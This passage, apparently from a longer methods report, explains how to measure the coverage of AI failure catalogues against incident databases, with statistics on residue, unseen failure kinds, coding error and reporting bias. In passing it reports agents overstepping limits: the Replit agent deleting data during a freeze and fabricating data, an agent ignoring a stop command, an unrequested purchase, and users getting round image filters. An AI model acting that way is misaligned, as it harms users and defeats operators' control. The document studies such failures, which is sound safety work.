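An incident could have several modes. In three groups, the counts for each mode add up to slightly more than the group's total, presumably because the team counted each incident only once in that total.

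Li and colleagues were building a taxonomy and didn't report how many incidents failed to fit the original list, but their counts put a limit on the number. The first three groups add up to 239, so at most 239 of the 499 incidents had any failure mode outside the use group. At least 260, or 52%, had only use-related modes. On a strict reading, a list confined to engineering failures would therefore cover at most 48% of the incidents. That limit falls to 31% without the mode for collecting people's data without their consent, which might not count as an engineering failure because it doesn't stop a product from working.

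Lists of harms covered the same incidents much better. The team began with two earlier harm taxonomies, added privacy harms from a third, and ended with 41 harms. Only one was missing from the literature they had reviewed. They called it "overburdening ecosystems" and gave the example of magazines that closed their online submission pages because of a flood of poor AI-generated stories. Harm lists probably did better because a harm is the same whether the system malfunctioned or did what a fraudster wanted.

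### Is misuse a gap?

Whether those 260 incidents count against the engineering list depends on whether misuse belongs in a failure catalogue at all.

The argument for including misuse is that hazard analysis concerns any damage a system could do, and fraud is an obvious danger of a voice-cloning tool. Developers can also take steps against misuse, such as requiring the consent of the person whose voice or face a user wants to copy. Leaving misuse out would ignore many of the people who get hurt. Most of the incidents Li and colleagues studied harmed people who had not used the system, and use-related modes were the most frequent cause in those cases.

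The case against adding a "malicious use" row to a catalogue is that software that clones a voice perfectly for a fraudster has not malfunctioned. The row would describe a person's intention and give an engineer no component to examine. Incidents would also fit it so easily that it could make the catalogue look far more complete without making it more informative. Security teams already have separate methods for working out who might attack or abuse a system.

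It seems fairest to judge each catalogue by what it claims to list. Raji and colleagues wrote about products that don't work, so most misuse doesn't count against their catalogue. A general checklist for generative AI that omits misuse has a serious gap, at least for systems that produce images, audio or video, where malicious use was the most common failure mode. Omitting misuse matters less for older kinds of AI. Li and colleagues contrast their finding on malicious use with an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving many kinds of AI, in which most harms were not malicious.

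Some misuse involves a technical failure. If an image generator has a filter against sexual pictures of real people and a user gets round it, the filter has failed, and an engineering list should have a category for that. If the developer never built a filter, a coder could choose "missing safety features" from the list by Raji and colleagues. That label is fair when a reasonable developer would have included the safeguard. But a coder can always imagine, in hindsight, a safeguard that would have prevented the harm, so applying the label to every deepfake would force some incidents into a category they don't fit.

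A tester should therefore report coverage both with and without misuse. The engineering modes cover at most 48% of the 499 incidents if misuse and the other use-related problems are in scope. Excluding incidents with only use-related modes raises coverage to 100%, but only because the team had revised the other modes to fit the remaining incidents.

### The Agent Incident Registry

Coverage in the Agent Incident Registry also depends on scope. All 451 in-scope records have a code from OWASP's list for AI agents, but Kumar and colleagues had excluded another 36 as out of scope. These are mainly failures of perception or planning in systems without generative AI. Excluding them is defensible because OWASP wrote its list for software agents. But the registry's own definition of an agent includes physical autonomous systems, and if the 36 are counted, the list covers 93% of the records.

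The difference may be larger for records of actual harm. The registry has 44 records of physical systems without generative AI, and 43 of those involved actual harm. If all 36 excluded records also involved actual harm, the list would cover 148 of the 184 such records, or 80%.

A scope rule had already removed other awkward cases. The registry excludes deepfakes, disputes over training data, audits of biased output, and classifiers that decide who is eligible for something. The team also set aside leads for which it couldn't retrieve a source, 52 of them when it froze the data. These rules are sensible for a registry of agent failures, but they also kept the incidents most likely to be hard to classify under a list of agent risks out of the test.

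The rows are also so broad that it is hard to think of an in-scope incident that would receive no code. Under the registry's coding rules, "tool misuse" covers an agent that uses a legitimate tool unsafely within its privileges, and "rogue agents" covers one that behaves harmfully outside its intended function or authorised scope. Together, these two rows can cover almost any harmful action by an agent, since the agent must have acted either within its authority or outside it. Another row covers people who rely too much on an agent's output.

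The 451 records have 964 codes, an average of 2.14 each, and 175 records have only codes that came from fixed rules. The registry's separate scheme for how each event began leaves more unresolved. One of its eight families is "other", which still contains 113 events that the next editor could examine.

Kumar and colleagues were right to give no agreement statistic. Their second reviewer could see the labels, so the statistic would have measured how often that reviewer objected to a label, not how often two people independently choose the same one. Agreement would also mean little for the codes that came from rules, because the same rules always give the same answer. To get a useful figure, the team could remove the labels from a random sample, including some of the 36 excluded records, and have two outsiders code both scope and category. Outsiders would also help because the team's employer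 sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses.

### Forced fits and broad categories

Planted misfits can show whether a coder tends to force incidents into categories, but the tester also needs to find forced fits among the real incidents. One way is to compare the plain sentence the coder wrote before opening the catalogue with the row's definition, phrase by phrase. If the coder had to ignore part of the definition, the fit is partial at best.

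A second check is whether an analyst who had read the row before the event would have thought of this failure. "Incomplete testing" is true of the Replit deletion, but it would hardly have prompted anyone to ask whether the agent could delete data during a freeze. Coders can mark each fit as full or partial, and the tester can then report coverage with and without the partial fits.

Broad categories can hide gaps in a catalogue even when every incident fits one fully. For *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used software to group 264,776 news reports into 54,386 incidents, and a language model to label the incidents under the MIT domain taxonomy. The most common subdomain was "lack of capability or robustness", at 19.78%, or about 10,800 incidents if that figure is a share of incidents. The label would fit a robotaxi that misjudges a cyclist, a mistranslated sentence, or a detector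 that takes a bag of chips for a gun. None of these would be left without a category, but an analyst who reads "lack of capability or robustness" on a checklist learns only that the system might not work.

The share is also uncertain. On a test set labelled by experts, the model's macro-F1 for subdomains was 0.37. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1, counts both missed and wrong labels as errors, and gives rare and common subdomains equal weight. The experts agreed with one another reasonably well, with a kappa of 0.74. A model that is weak on rare categories may put some of their incidents in common ones, which would make a large category larger. Zhang and colleagues warn that incidents in broad categories such as "other" may reflect new or poorly captured risks and not just labelling errors. The same applies to broad categories with more informative names, though fewer people will think to check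 them.

A large category isn't necessarily too broad. Malicious use accounts for 198 of the incidents Li and colleagues studied, but many of those involve deepfakes and call for similar controls. "Boundary violation", which Wang and colleagues assigned to 261 of their 695 incidents (38%), is more mixed. It covers any agent that goes beyond what the user understood the task to be. In one incident, an agent that was asked to find cheap eggs bought a dozen. In another, an image tool that was asked for a more professional headshot lightened an Asian student's skin and gave her blue eyes. Both did more than the user had asked, so both fit a taxonomy of how people and agents interact. An engineer could prevent the first with a confirmation step before purchases. The second probably needs different training data or better testing for bias, which an engineer is unlikely to think of from the label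 "boundary violation".

To find categories that mix several kinds of failure, the tester can draw perhaps 50 incidents from each of the largest categories and note what control would have prevented each incident. If the incidents fall into groups with no control in common, the category contains several kinds of failure. The tester should then check whether the category's definition would lead an analyst to each kind, and report any that it would not as hidden residue, even though the coders assigned the category correctly.

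### Collecting the misfits

In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) show how to turn items that fit no category into new categories, although they classified responses to incidents rather than failures. They started from MIT's taxonomy of risk mitigations, which has 23 subcategories drawn from 13 published frameworks. They then used GPT-5-mini to extract what companies, courts and others had done in response to AI incidents from 9,705 news articles, about 6,900 of which mentioned some action.

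The model then grouped these actions into draft categories in batches of 2,000 incidents, without having to use the existing taxonomy. The team compared the drafts with that taxonomy by hand and clustered whatever did not match. This produced nine new subcategories, seven of them in four new categories, such as legal and regulatory enforcement. Someone testing a failure catalogue could also draft categories before looking at the old list, which is a good way to avoid forced fits.

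The model assigned 23,994 labels, of which 14,365 belonged to old subcategories and 9,629 to new ones. Popchanovska and colleagues describe this as a 67% increase, which is the number of new labels divided by the number of old ones. But 40% of all labels belonged to subcategories missing from the original taxonomy. These figures count labels on news articles, so a widely reported incident counts many times.

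The scope problem with misuse also appears here. One of the new categories is "avoidance and denial", for organisations that rejected responsibility or denied that any harm had occurred. These responses are common, but they don't mitigate anything, so a list of mitigations had good reason to leave them out. None of these figures measures how well any catalogue covers failures.

### Adding, splitting and redefining categories

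A catalogue with a new row for every incident that fits no category would soon be too long to use. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests counting a failure as new if the fixes made for earlier failures would not address it. For a catalogue, this means adding a row when the controls suggested by the existing rows would not have stopped the incident.

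Whether two incidents can share a row depends on how specific the controls are, so the tester has to state this. After the Replit deletion, a developer might have enforced freezes outside the model. That would not have prevented the PocketOS deletion, in which the agent misread a routine task. Requiring human approval before any agent could delete live data could have stopped both. For a general checklist, "require approval for destructive actions" is about the right level of detail, and the two deletions can share a row.

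A single incident justifies a new row in the catalogue if the failure could kill someone or destroy something irreplaceable. Otherwise, it's reasonable to keep the incident on a published list of unplaced cases until a similar one is found, because a row based on one event tends to include its accidental details.

Splitting a category makes sense when its incidents need different controls. Wang and colleagues separated failures in which the user had no time to stop the agent from those in which the user tried to stop it and could not. An undo function or a delay would help with the first, and a working stop button with the second. A split can also go too far. When Li and colleagues divided implementation failures, they counted 56 occurrences of hallucination and two of failure of commonsense reasoning. The smaller category may deserve a row in a checklist, but two occurrences are too few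 to show whether coders can tell it apart from similar categories.

Some incidents fit no category because a category's wording is narrower than the idea behind it. Microsoft's "side effects" row, for example, describes a system trained by trial and reward. If a coder rejects the row for an incident only because the developer trained the agent another way, the editor can drop the reference to training. The editor should then test whether the new wording covers the incidents that the old wording wrongly excluded and still excludes the one in which an agent ignored a stop command.

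Editors should merge two rows when coders can't tell them apart and the same controls apply to both. Wang and colleagues' "boundary violation" category became so large partly because they merged into it the incidents in which users couldn't tell what an agent could reach. Editors should be slower to delete a row that has no incidents. Li and colleagues leave unused modes out of their results, which is fine in a description of incidents, but a hazard checklist exists partly to cover failures that haven't happened yet.

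Every revision makes old and new results harder to compare, a problem Sidhu and colleagues list among those still unsolved for incident taxonomies. Editors can make comparison easier by numbering versions, keeping the old labels, and publishing a table matching old rows to new ones. They should also avoid revising rows halfway through a sample. The method of Li, Hays and colleagues for estimating how often new kinds of failure will appear requires that a failure once counted as familiar stay familiar, but splitting a row can make it count as new again.

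A revised catalogue needs to be tested on new incidents because it will fit the ones that prompted the revision. Wang and colleagues revised their categories and recoded the same random subset of 200 incidents over more than sixteen rounds, so a good fit to those 200 is no evidence that the categories are complete.

In a better check, they also drew 280 records from the 2,775 that their search had passed over, found 23 in-scope incidents, and could place all 23 in existing categories. This is encouraging, but if one incident in ten needed a new category, all 23 would still fit about 9% of the time. The people who placed the incidents had also written the categories, some of which are very broad.

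The simplest safeguard is to set some incidents aside before anyone reads them. With 300 incidents, a tester could code 200, revise the catalogue, and give the other 100 to coders who had no part in the revision. If the catalogue is meant for future systems, the 100 should be the most recent. The tester should report coverage from those 100 alone. If those incidents lead to another revision, the next version will need to be tested on new ones.

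## Estimating coverage from the classified sample

Once the codes are final, the tester can calculate coverage by occurrences by dividing the number of incidents that fitted the catalogue by the number that could test it. In the invented sample of 100 incidents from the previous section, 65 could test the catalogue and 60 of those fitted, so coverage is 92%. Another random sample would give a somewhat different figure, so the result needs a margin of error. The exact binomial interval, which most statistics packages calculate, gives a range of 83% to 97% for true coverage. A rival catalogue that scored 88% on a sample of the same size might well have higher true coverage.

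A perfect score needs a margin of error too.

### Zero misfits in 133 incidents

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) sorts threats to AI systems into nine domains: misuse, poisoning, privacy, adversarial, biases, unreliable outputs, drift, supply chain and IP threat. Huwyler reviewed 133 incidents from AIID and reported that every one fitted the taxonomy. Misuse accounted for 81 incidents (61%), unreliable outputs for 36 (27%) and supply chain for 7 (5%). Huwyler doesn't break down the other nine incidents by domain.

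The upper 95% limit on residue is the share *g* at which the chance that all *n* incidents fit, (1 − *g*)<sup>*n*</sup>, has fallen to 5%:

(1 − *g*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

*g* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a side effect. For 133 incidents it gives 2.2%, so coverage would be at least 97.8%. For samples above about 30, 3/*n* is a good approximation.

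| Incidents, all of which fit | Upper 95% limit on residue | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 12.2% | 13.0% |
| 65 | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| 133 | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The 2.2% limit applies to occurrences, not to kinds of failure. In a database the size of AIID, 2.2% is about 30 incidents, each of which could be a different kind of failure.

### Whether the 2.2% holds

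The formula assumes random sampling, but it is unclear how Huwyler chose his 133 incidents. He describes them in his methods section as incidents with production systems from 2019 to 2025, but in his results section as incidents reported between 30 May and 17 November 2025. If the first description is right, he must have selected them from a much larger number, and he doesn't explain how. If the second is right, they may be all or most of the incidents from those months. In that case, there would be little or no sampling error for that period, and the 2.2% would only be useful as a forecast for later incidents of the same sort.

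Later incidents may well be of a different kind. In MIT's *incident timeline*, the share of AIID incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share attributed to lack of capability or robustness fell. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of reported incidents. A sample from late 2025 will therefore contain many deepfakes and comparatively few of the failures that an engineering checklist mostly covers.

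The findings also differ between the two sections. In the methods section, unreliable outputs and biases are the most prevalent failures, whereas in the results section misuse ranks first and biases have low counts. Perhaps one passage describes an earlier round of the analysis, but a reader still can't tell which incidents the 100% refers to.

The many cases of misuse also make the sample less informative than its size suggests. Any catalogue with a row for misuse will fit nearly all of those 81 incidents, so it is mainly the other 52 that could reveal gaps. All 52 fit, which gives an upper limit of 5.6% on the misfit rate for incidents other than misuse.

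The limit also assumes correct coding. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers of a trial that reports no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. The equivalent question for a catalogue is whether the coder would have recognised a misfit. If the coder recognises only 60% of misfits, the limit rises from 2.2% to 3.7%, and at 10% it rises to 22%. A coder who has to choose one of the nine domains can never report a misfit, so no limit can be calculated.

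Huwyler doesn't report who coded the incidents, whether a second person checked them, or whether "no category fits" was an option. He gives no measure of agreement, such as kappa. The perfect score is a little suspicious, because people who can flag misfits usually flag some fitting incidents by mistake. A coder who wrongly flagged 5% of fitting incidents would have only about a 1 in 900 chance of flagging none out of 133. At 2%, the chance would still be only 7%. So either the coder was very reluctant to use the "no category fits" option or there was no such option.

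Everything probably fitted mainly because the domains are broad. Misuse covers any use of AI for "unintended, unethical, or malicious purposes". Unreliable outputs covers illogical, invented or false output that nobody manipulated the system into producing. Together, they cover most of what people can do wrong with a generative system and much of what it can get wrong by itself.

The domains are divided into 53 narrower sub-threats (52 in one passage), which would have made a harder test. The Replit deletion happened in July 2025, within both periods Huwyler gives. If it was among the 133, it presumably went under unreliable outputs, whose sub-threats are factual hallucination, source fabrication, logical inconsistency, incorrect summarization and unsafe content generation. The agent's fabricated data might count as a hallucination. But none of the 53 sub-threats describes an agent that runs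 a command its user has forbidden, although the paper's subtitle includes agentic AI. On a strict reading, the incident would be residue at the sub-threat level.

The incidents weren't fully independent of the taxonomy either. Huwyler drew on AIID when he decided which sub-threats to prioritise, and his literature search ran until November 2025, the month the shorter incident period ends. A split by date would have required him to finish the taxonomy first.

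Huwyler recommends using the taxonomy as a definitive "Audit Checklist" for completeness. An auditor who relies on this would assume that a system checked against all 53 sub-threats has no other kinds of threat to check for. The evidence for the taxonomy's coverage is one analysis that placed 133 reported incidents under nine broad headings, six of which had nine incidents between them. This supports treating the list as a useful source of questions, but not as proof that an audit is complete.

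The limit also applies only to reported incidents. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a similar restriction in medicine, where regulatory guidance advises drug companies against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is. Failures that never reach AIID could fit the taxonomy much worse, and no calculation on the 133 would reveal this.

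### Estimating the kinds that no incident has shown

A confidence limit on residue doesn't show how many kinds of failure are missing from the sample. Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many insect species live in a forest from a catch of a few hundred insects. Their methods rely mainly on species caught only once or twice, because if new species keep turning up as single specimens, the forest probably holds many more.

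To use these methods, the tester sorts every incident into kinds, including the incidents that fit no category. Let *n* be the number of incidents, *f*<sub>1</sub> the number of kinds seen exactly once and *f*<sub>2</sub> the number seen exactly twice. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

chance that the next incident is of an unseen kind ≈ *f*<sub>1</sub> / *n*

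To see why, suppose the tester removes one incident at random and looks for its kind among the rest. The kind will be absent only if that incident was its only example, and the chance of picking such an incident is *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n*. The chance that the next new incident belongs to a kind not yet in the sample is nearly the same. *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* (Schmitz and Rahmann, 2025) explains that the estimate assumes a random sample from an infinite population with a finite number of kinds. It doesn't assume that all kinds are equally common.

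Chao's lower bound, named after the statistician Anne Chao, estimates how many kinds remain unseen:

*f*<sub>0</sub> ≥ *f*<sub>1</sub>² / (2*f*<sub>2</sub>)

If every kind were equally common and appeared λ times on average, the number of kinds seen once would be about λ times the number never seen, and the number seen twice would be about λ/2 times the number seen once. Then *f*<sub>1</sub>/*f*<sub>0</sub> equals 2*f*<sub>2</sub>/*f*<sub>1</sub>, and solving for *f*<sub>0</sub> gives the formula. In practice, some kinds are much rarer than others, so more go unseen than the formula predicts, and it gives only a lower bound. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* multiplies the bound by (*n* − 1)/*n*, which hardly matters in large samples, and replaces it with *f*<sub>1</sub>(*f*<sub>1</sub> − 1)/2 when no kind appears exactly twice.

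Suppose the 65 incidents from the earlier example fall into 18 kinds, of which 8 appear once and 4 appear twice. The Good–Turing estimate is 8/65, so the next incident has about a 12% chance of being a new kind. Chao's lower bound on the number of unseen kinds is 8²/(2 × 4) = 8, which gives at least 26 kinds in total. If the catalogue has rows for 14 of the 18 observed kinds, it covers 78% of them.

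The catalogue's coverage of all 26 kinds is less certain, because it may already have rows for some of the unseen ones. Coverage is 54% if none of the 8 unseen kinds has a row and 85% if all of them do. This range reflects the uncertainty better than the 78% does, though there may also be more than 26 kinds.

These estimates can be unreliable in small samples. A rough standard error for the Good–Turing estimate is √(*f*<sub>1</sub> + 2*f*<sub>2</sub>)/*n*, which is 6 percentage points here, so the true chance could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 25%. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which the true values are known. A language model answered the same question about oil producers 15 times, and its answers fell into six groups, three of which appeared once and two twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance of a new answer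 was 20%, close to the 21% in the paper's probability model of the example. Chao's formula gave 2.25 unseen answers, but the probability model contained 21, each with a 1% chance of appearing.

With failures too, the Good–Turing estimate may be roughly right about the chance that the next incident is of an unseen kind, while Chao's lower bound falls far short of the number of rare kinds. A tester should therefore not treat that bound as a count of the rows the catalogue still lacks.

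A published test can be checked this way only if it gives the count for every row. Huwyler doesn't report how the remaining nine incidents are divided among six domains. If five of those domains had one incident each and the sixth had four, the Good–Turing estimate would be 3.8% and Chao's bound would be about ten further domains. If no domain had exactly one incident, both estimates would be zero.

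### Li and colleagues' 14 failure modes

Li and colleagues published the count for each of the 14 modes, listed in the table in the previous section. The three rarest have two, three and three incidents. The counts add up to 557 labels on 499 incidents because one incident could have several modes. Schmitz and Rahmann's review excludes such data, but a variant called Chao2 handles it by counting the incidents in which each mode appears, and its formula has the same form as before. *STADS* (2018), which treats software testing as a search for undiscovered species, uses Chao2 this way. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, trace how statisticians have used the same lower bound since the 1980s. For Good–Turing, dividing the number of modes seen once by 499 estimates how many new modes the next incident will add on average.

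No mode appears exactly once, and only failure of commonsense reasoning appears exactly twice. The Good–Turing estimate (0/499) and Chao's bound (0²/(2 × 1)) are therefore both zero. *Exploring the impact of clonal definition on B-cell diversity* gives the usual interpretation, that undetected species are unlikely when every known species has turned up at least twice. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that the list of 14 modes is complete.

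That conclusion depends on the modes existing independently of anyone classifying them, as species do. But Li and colleagues expanded and refined their modes while reading these same incidents. People who build categories seldom keep one for a single event. They widen a neighbouring category or merge two small ones, which reduces the number of categories seen only once. The team did something similar when coding types of output. It began with computer code as a separate type, then merged it with text because only three incidents involved code.

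A tester who follows the previous section's advice and keeps a lone misfit on a list of unplaced cases will get the same effect by forgetting to count that list, because every unplaced incident that is the only one of its kind belongs in *f*<sub>1</sub>.

Both estimates are sensitive to how the builders divided failures into modes. Suppose another team put the two failures of commonsense reasoning in separate modes, and split each of the two modes with three incidents into one mode with two incidents and another with one. There would then be 17 modes, with four seen once and two seen twice. Chao's bound would rise from zero to four unseen modes, and the Good–Turing estimate from zero to 0.8%, even though at most 8 of the 557 labels would have changed.

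Vipulanandan and colleagues propose a correction for small samples that moves an estimate towards a neutral middle value when a large share of the observed kinds appeared only once. It wouldn't help here because no kind appeared only once, so their measure of fragility is zero and the corrected estimate stays at zero. The correction addresses chance error in sampling, but the problem with the 14 modes is that their builders had already seen the sample.

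The unused modes that Li and colleagues left out of the 14 affect coverage by kinds but neither estimate, since they may describe some of the failures not yet seen in the incidents.

To get a fair estimate, the team could apply the 14 modes unchanged to incidents from after the study. Each incident that fits none of the modes would count as a separate kind, except that incidents the same control would have prevented would count as one kind. If no kind appeared exactly once in several hundred new incidents, that would be decent evidence that few common modes are missing.

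### Correcting for coding error

The calculations so far allow for misfits that the coder missed, but they treat every incident flagged "no category fits" as a real misfit. Coders also flag incidents that do fit, for instance because they overlooked a row. When misfits are rare, these false alarms can easily outnumber the correct flags.

Suppose 2% of incidents truly have no category. The coder recognises 60% of those, and wrongly flags 5% of the incidents that do fit. In 1,000 incidents, that gives:

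| | Flagged "no category fits" | Given a category | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No row exists | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| A row exists | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 61 | 939 | 1,000 |

The observed residue is 6.1%, three times the true figure. Only 12 of the 61 flagged incidents are real gaps, so an editor who wrote a new row for each flagged kind would mostly duplicate existing rows. Eight more real gaps are among the incidents that were given a category, so the editor would miss them.

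Epidemiologists face the same problem when a test misdiagnoses some patients, and they correct for it with the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it from the two ways in which a positive result can arise. If *g* is the true residue, *s* the share of real misfits that the coder flags and *w* the share of fitting incidents wrongly flagged, then

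observed residue = *s g* + *w*(1 − *g*)

*g* = (observed residue − *w*) / (*s* − *w*)

In the example, (0.061 − 0.05)/(0.60 − 0.05) gives the true 2%. If the coder flags real misfits and fitting incidents equally often, the flags give no information about how many incidents are misfits, and the formula is undefined because *s* − *w* is zero.

The correction is very sensitive to *w* when residue is low. With the same observed residue of 6.1%, a false-alarm rate of 4% instead of 5% gives a true residue of 3.8%, and a rate of 6% gives 0.2%. If the observed residue is below *w*, the formula gives a negative number. The tester should then report an estimate of zero and warn that the error rates may be wrong.

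*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* says that the method needs unbiased estimates of accuracy for the particular application. A tester therefore can't borrow *s* and *w* from a study of another catalogue. The tester can't get them from kappa either, because kappa measures only agreement. The planted misfits described earlier give a value for *s*, but it is probably too high, because a tester is likely to plant obvious cases and real misfits are often subtle.

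For most tests, rereading is better than correcting. An experienced reviewer who hasn't seen the coders' reasons can reread all 61 flagged incidents in a few days and remove most of the 49 false alarms, which brings the observed residue down to about 1.2%. Finding the eight missed incidents is harder because they are scattered among 939 unflagged ones. A random check of 100 unflagged incidents would contain none of the eight about 40% of the time. If the check finds nothing, the tester should therefore report an upper limit on the missed misfits, calculated as for Huwyler's 133, rather than zero.

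Coding errors also distort the estimates of unseen kinds. A false alarm often looks like a new kind of failure, which adds to *f*<sub>1</sub>, while a forced fit removes a real new kind from the count. Errors in reading DNA cause the same problem in biology, where they can make one microbe look like a new species. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* estimates the true number of single sightings from the counts of more frequent species. A sample of incidents is usually small enough for the tester to reread the records of every kind that appears only once or twice, which is easier to defend than a statistical correction.

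### What a coverage report must state

- The catalogue's version and date, its scope, and whether the coders used its broad headings or its detailed rows.
- The source of the incidents, the dates of the events, how the tester chose them, and whether the catalogue's makers had used any of them.
- How many incidents were out of scope, had too little information, were disputed, fitted a category, or fitted none.
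- Who coded the incidents, whether they could answer "no category fits", and how often they agreed on that answer before any discussion.
- Coverage by occurrences with a 95% interval, or an upper limit on residue if there were no misfits, both with and without misuse and inferred causes.
- The number of incidents in every row, including empty rows, and the number of kinds seen once and twice, with the misfits counted among them.
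- The estimated rates of missed misfits and false alarms, how the tester obtained them, and the coverage figure before and after any correction.
- A list of the misfits, with their database numbers and the nearest row for each.

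## How reporting bias limits what the result shows

Reporting bias is the tendency of some kinds of failure to reach a database far more often than others. The margins of error in the previous section allow for chance and coding mistakes, but not for this bias, which can distort a coverage figure much more than sampling error does. A larger sample doesn't reduce it.

### From failure to record

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages between a failure and its entry in a public incident database. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to an AI system, and make a record that survives. The record then has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to collect the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

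Two contrasting cases illustrate this. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), a study of the 962 incidents in AIID in March 2025, describes Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which began posting racist, sexist and antisemitic messages on Twitter within 24 hours of its release. In the second case, which is invented, a lender uses a model trained on old data to decide who gets a loan. The local economy has changed since then, and each year the model refuses more people who would have repaid.

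| Stage | Tay | The credit model |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Anyone on Twitter could see the messages | A refused applicant sees only a refusal, and the lender never learns who would have repaid |
| Attribution to AI | Microsoft had presented Tay as a chatbot | Applicants may not know that a model made the decision |
| Recording | Users could save the messages | The lender keeps the decisions, but nothing marks them as errors |
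| Disclosure | The messages were already public, and a Microsoft vice-president wrote about them | The lender has little reason to tell anyone |
| Capture by a database | Contributors had plenty of articles to submit | There is no article to submit |
| Fit with the definition | Abusive messages are an alleged harm to people | A slow rise in errors has no obvious date or event |

The credit model's failure is probably never detected, because each wrong refusal looks exactly like a correct one and so neither the lender nor the applicant has a reason to investigate. An analyst at the lender might still discover the drift, for example by lending to a few people the model would have refused. Even then, the lender most likely wouldn't disclose the failure, because it can retrain the model without telling anyone.

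Companies seldom volunteer such information, even about incidents that are already public. AIID's editors tag reports that contain an official response from the organisation responsible. Richards and colleagues examined the 163 reports with this tag and found that 97% did not meet AIID's definition of a response. Many recorded the reactions of victims or legislators, or a comment that a journalist had obtained. Legal duties to report don't necessarily make the information public either. The EU AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that the authorities receiving them have no mandate to publish them.

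A chronic failure can reach a database if an outsider measures it. For example, AIID records a sepsis-prediction algorithm that made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised. Independent research revealed the discrepancy, which no single patient's case could have shown.

### Which incidents are likely to get in

Mengesha and colleagues sort incidents into three levels by their chance of inclusion. The chance is high for sudden, dramatic and new events that clearly involve AI and harm articulate, English-speaking people with resources. Their examples are shocking chatbot output that spreads online and a fatal collision that a regulator investigates.

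Incidents with a moderate chance of being reported are detectable, and somebody records them, but they are harder to attribute or less likely to be disclosed. This group includes algorithmic bias that a lawsuit reveals, failures that academics find, and terrorism-related incidents that governments keep quiet for national security.

Slow, diffuse harm to marginalised or remote people in unregulated fields is unlikely to be reported. The team's example is a credit model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where English isn't the main language. No victim can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone identifying the pattern.

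These levels are plausible, but the team reached them by reasoning about the stages and didn't measure how many incidents of each sort get through. They also expect the biases at different stages to multiply, so modest differences at each stage can produce a large one overall. If one kind of failure has a 90% chance of passing each of the six stages, 53% of its occurrences reach the database. With a 55% chance at each stage, under 3% do, about a nineteenth as many.

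### The effect on measured coverage

Suppose that 10% of all failures have no row in the catalogue, and that these failures are a twentieth as likely as the others to reach the database. Out of 1,000 failures, 100 would have no row. If all of the other 900 reached the database, only 5 of these 100 would. The tester would then find 5 misfits among 905 incidents, a residue of about 0.55%. The catalogue would seem to cover 99.4% of failures when it covers 90%.

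In general, if *g* is the true residue and *r* is the rate at which uncatalogued failures reach the database, relative to the rate for the others, then

observed residue = *r g* / (*r g* + 1 − *g*)

A tester can also work backwards from an observed residue *o*:

*g* = *o* / (*o* + *r*(1 − *o*))

| Reporting rate of uncatalogued failures, relative to the others | Observed residue if the true residue is 10% | True residue if the observed residue is 2.2% |
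|---|---|---|
| One twentieth | 0.55% | 31% |
| One fifth | 2.2% | 10% |
| The same | 10% | 2.2% |
| Three times as high | 25% | 0.7% |

The 2.2% in the last column is the upper limit on residue for Huwyler's 133 incidents, all of which fitted his taxonomy. Even with perfect coding and random sampling, that result would be compatible with a true residue of 10% if uncatalogued failures were a fifth as likely to be reported as catalogued ones. If they were a twentieth as likely, a catalogue that missed 10% of failures would still fit all 133 incidents 48% of the time. With the same reporting bias, a sample of 10,000 would give a very precise estimate of 0.55%, still far below the true 10%.

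Neither the Good–Turing estimate nor Chao's bound can account for a kind of failure that never reaches the database, because such a kind adds nothing to the number of kinds seen once or twice.

### When novelty reverses the bias

The case in the bottom row of the table is plausible. Richards and colleagues note that the press tends to cover incidents that are surprising or controversial, and a failure that nobody has seen before is often both. Such a failure is also likely to be missing from the catalogue, because its compilers hadn't seen it either. The Replit deletion made the news partly because it was a new kind of failure, which is also why Microsoft's 2019 list has no row for it.

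The direction of the bias therefore depends on why a failure has no row in the catalogue. Failures missing because they are new tend to be over-reported, at least at first, while those missing because they are hard to notice tend to be under-reported. Some hard-to-notice failures do have rows, since engineers know about them from theory or from their own systems. For example, GMF lists concept drift as a cause, so the failure of the lender's credit model would fit there. If many unreported failures already have rows, the catalogue covers a larger share of all failures than of reported ones.

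Both biases can affect the same test. Suppose 8% of failures are uncatalogued and reported at a twentieth of the normal rate because they are hidden, and another 2% are uncatalogued and reported at three times the normal rate because they are new. The observed residue is then 6.6%, not far from the true 10%. But 94% of the misfits are new failures, while four-fifths of all uncatalogued failures are hidden. An editor who added a row for every misfit would therefore address only a small part of the problem.

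A short literature search found no measurement of *r* for any failure catalogue. A tester can still show how much the result depends on *r* by giving the corrected residue for several values, as in the table. Readers should know if the catalogue looks adequate only when *r* is close to 1.

### Who and what the databases over-represent

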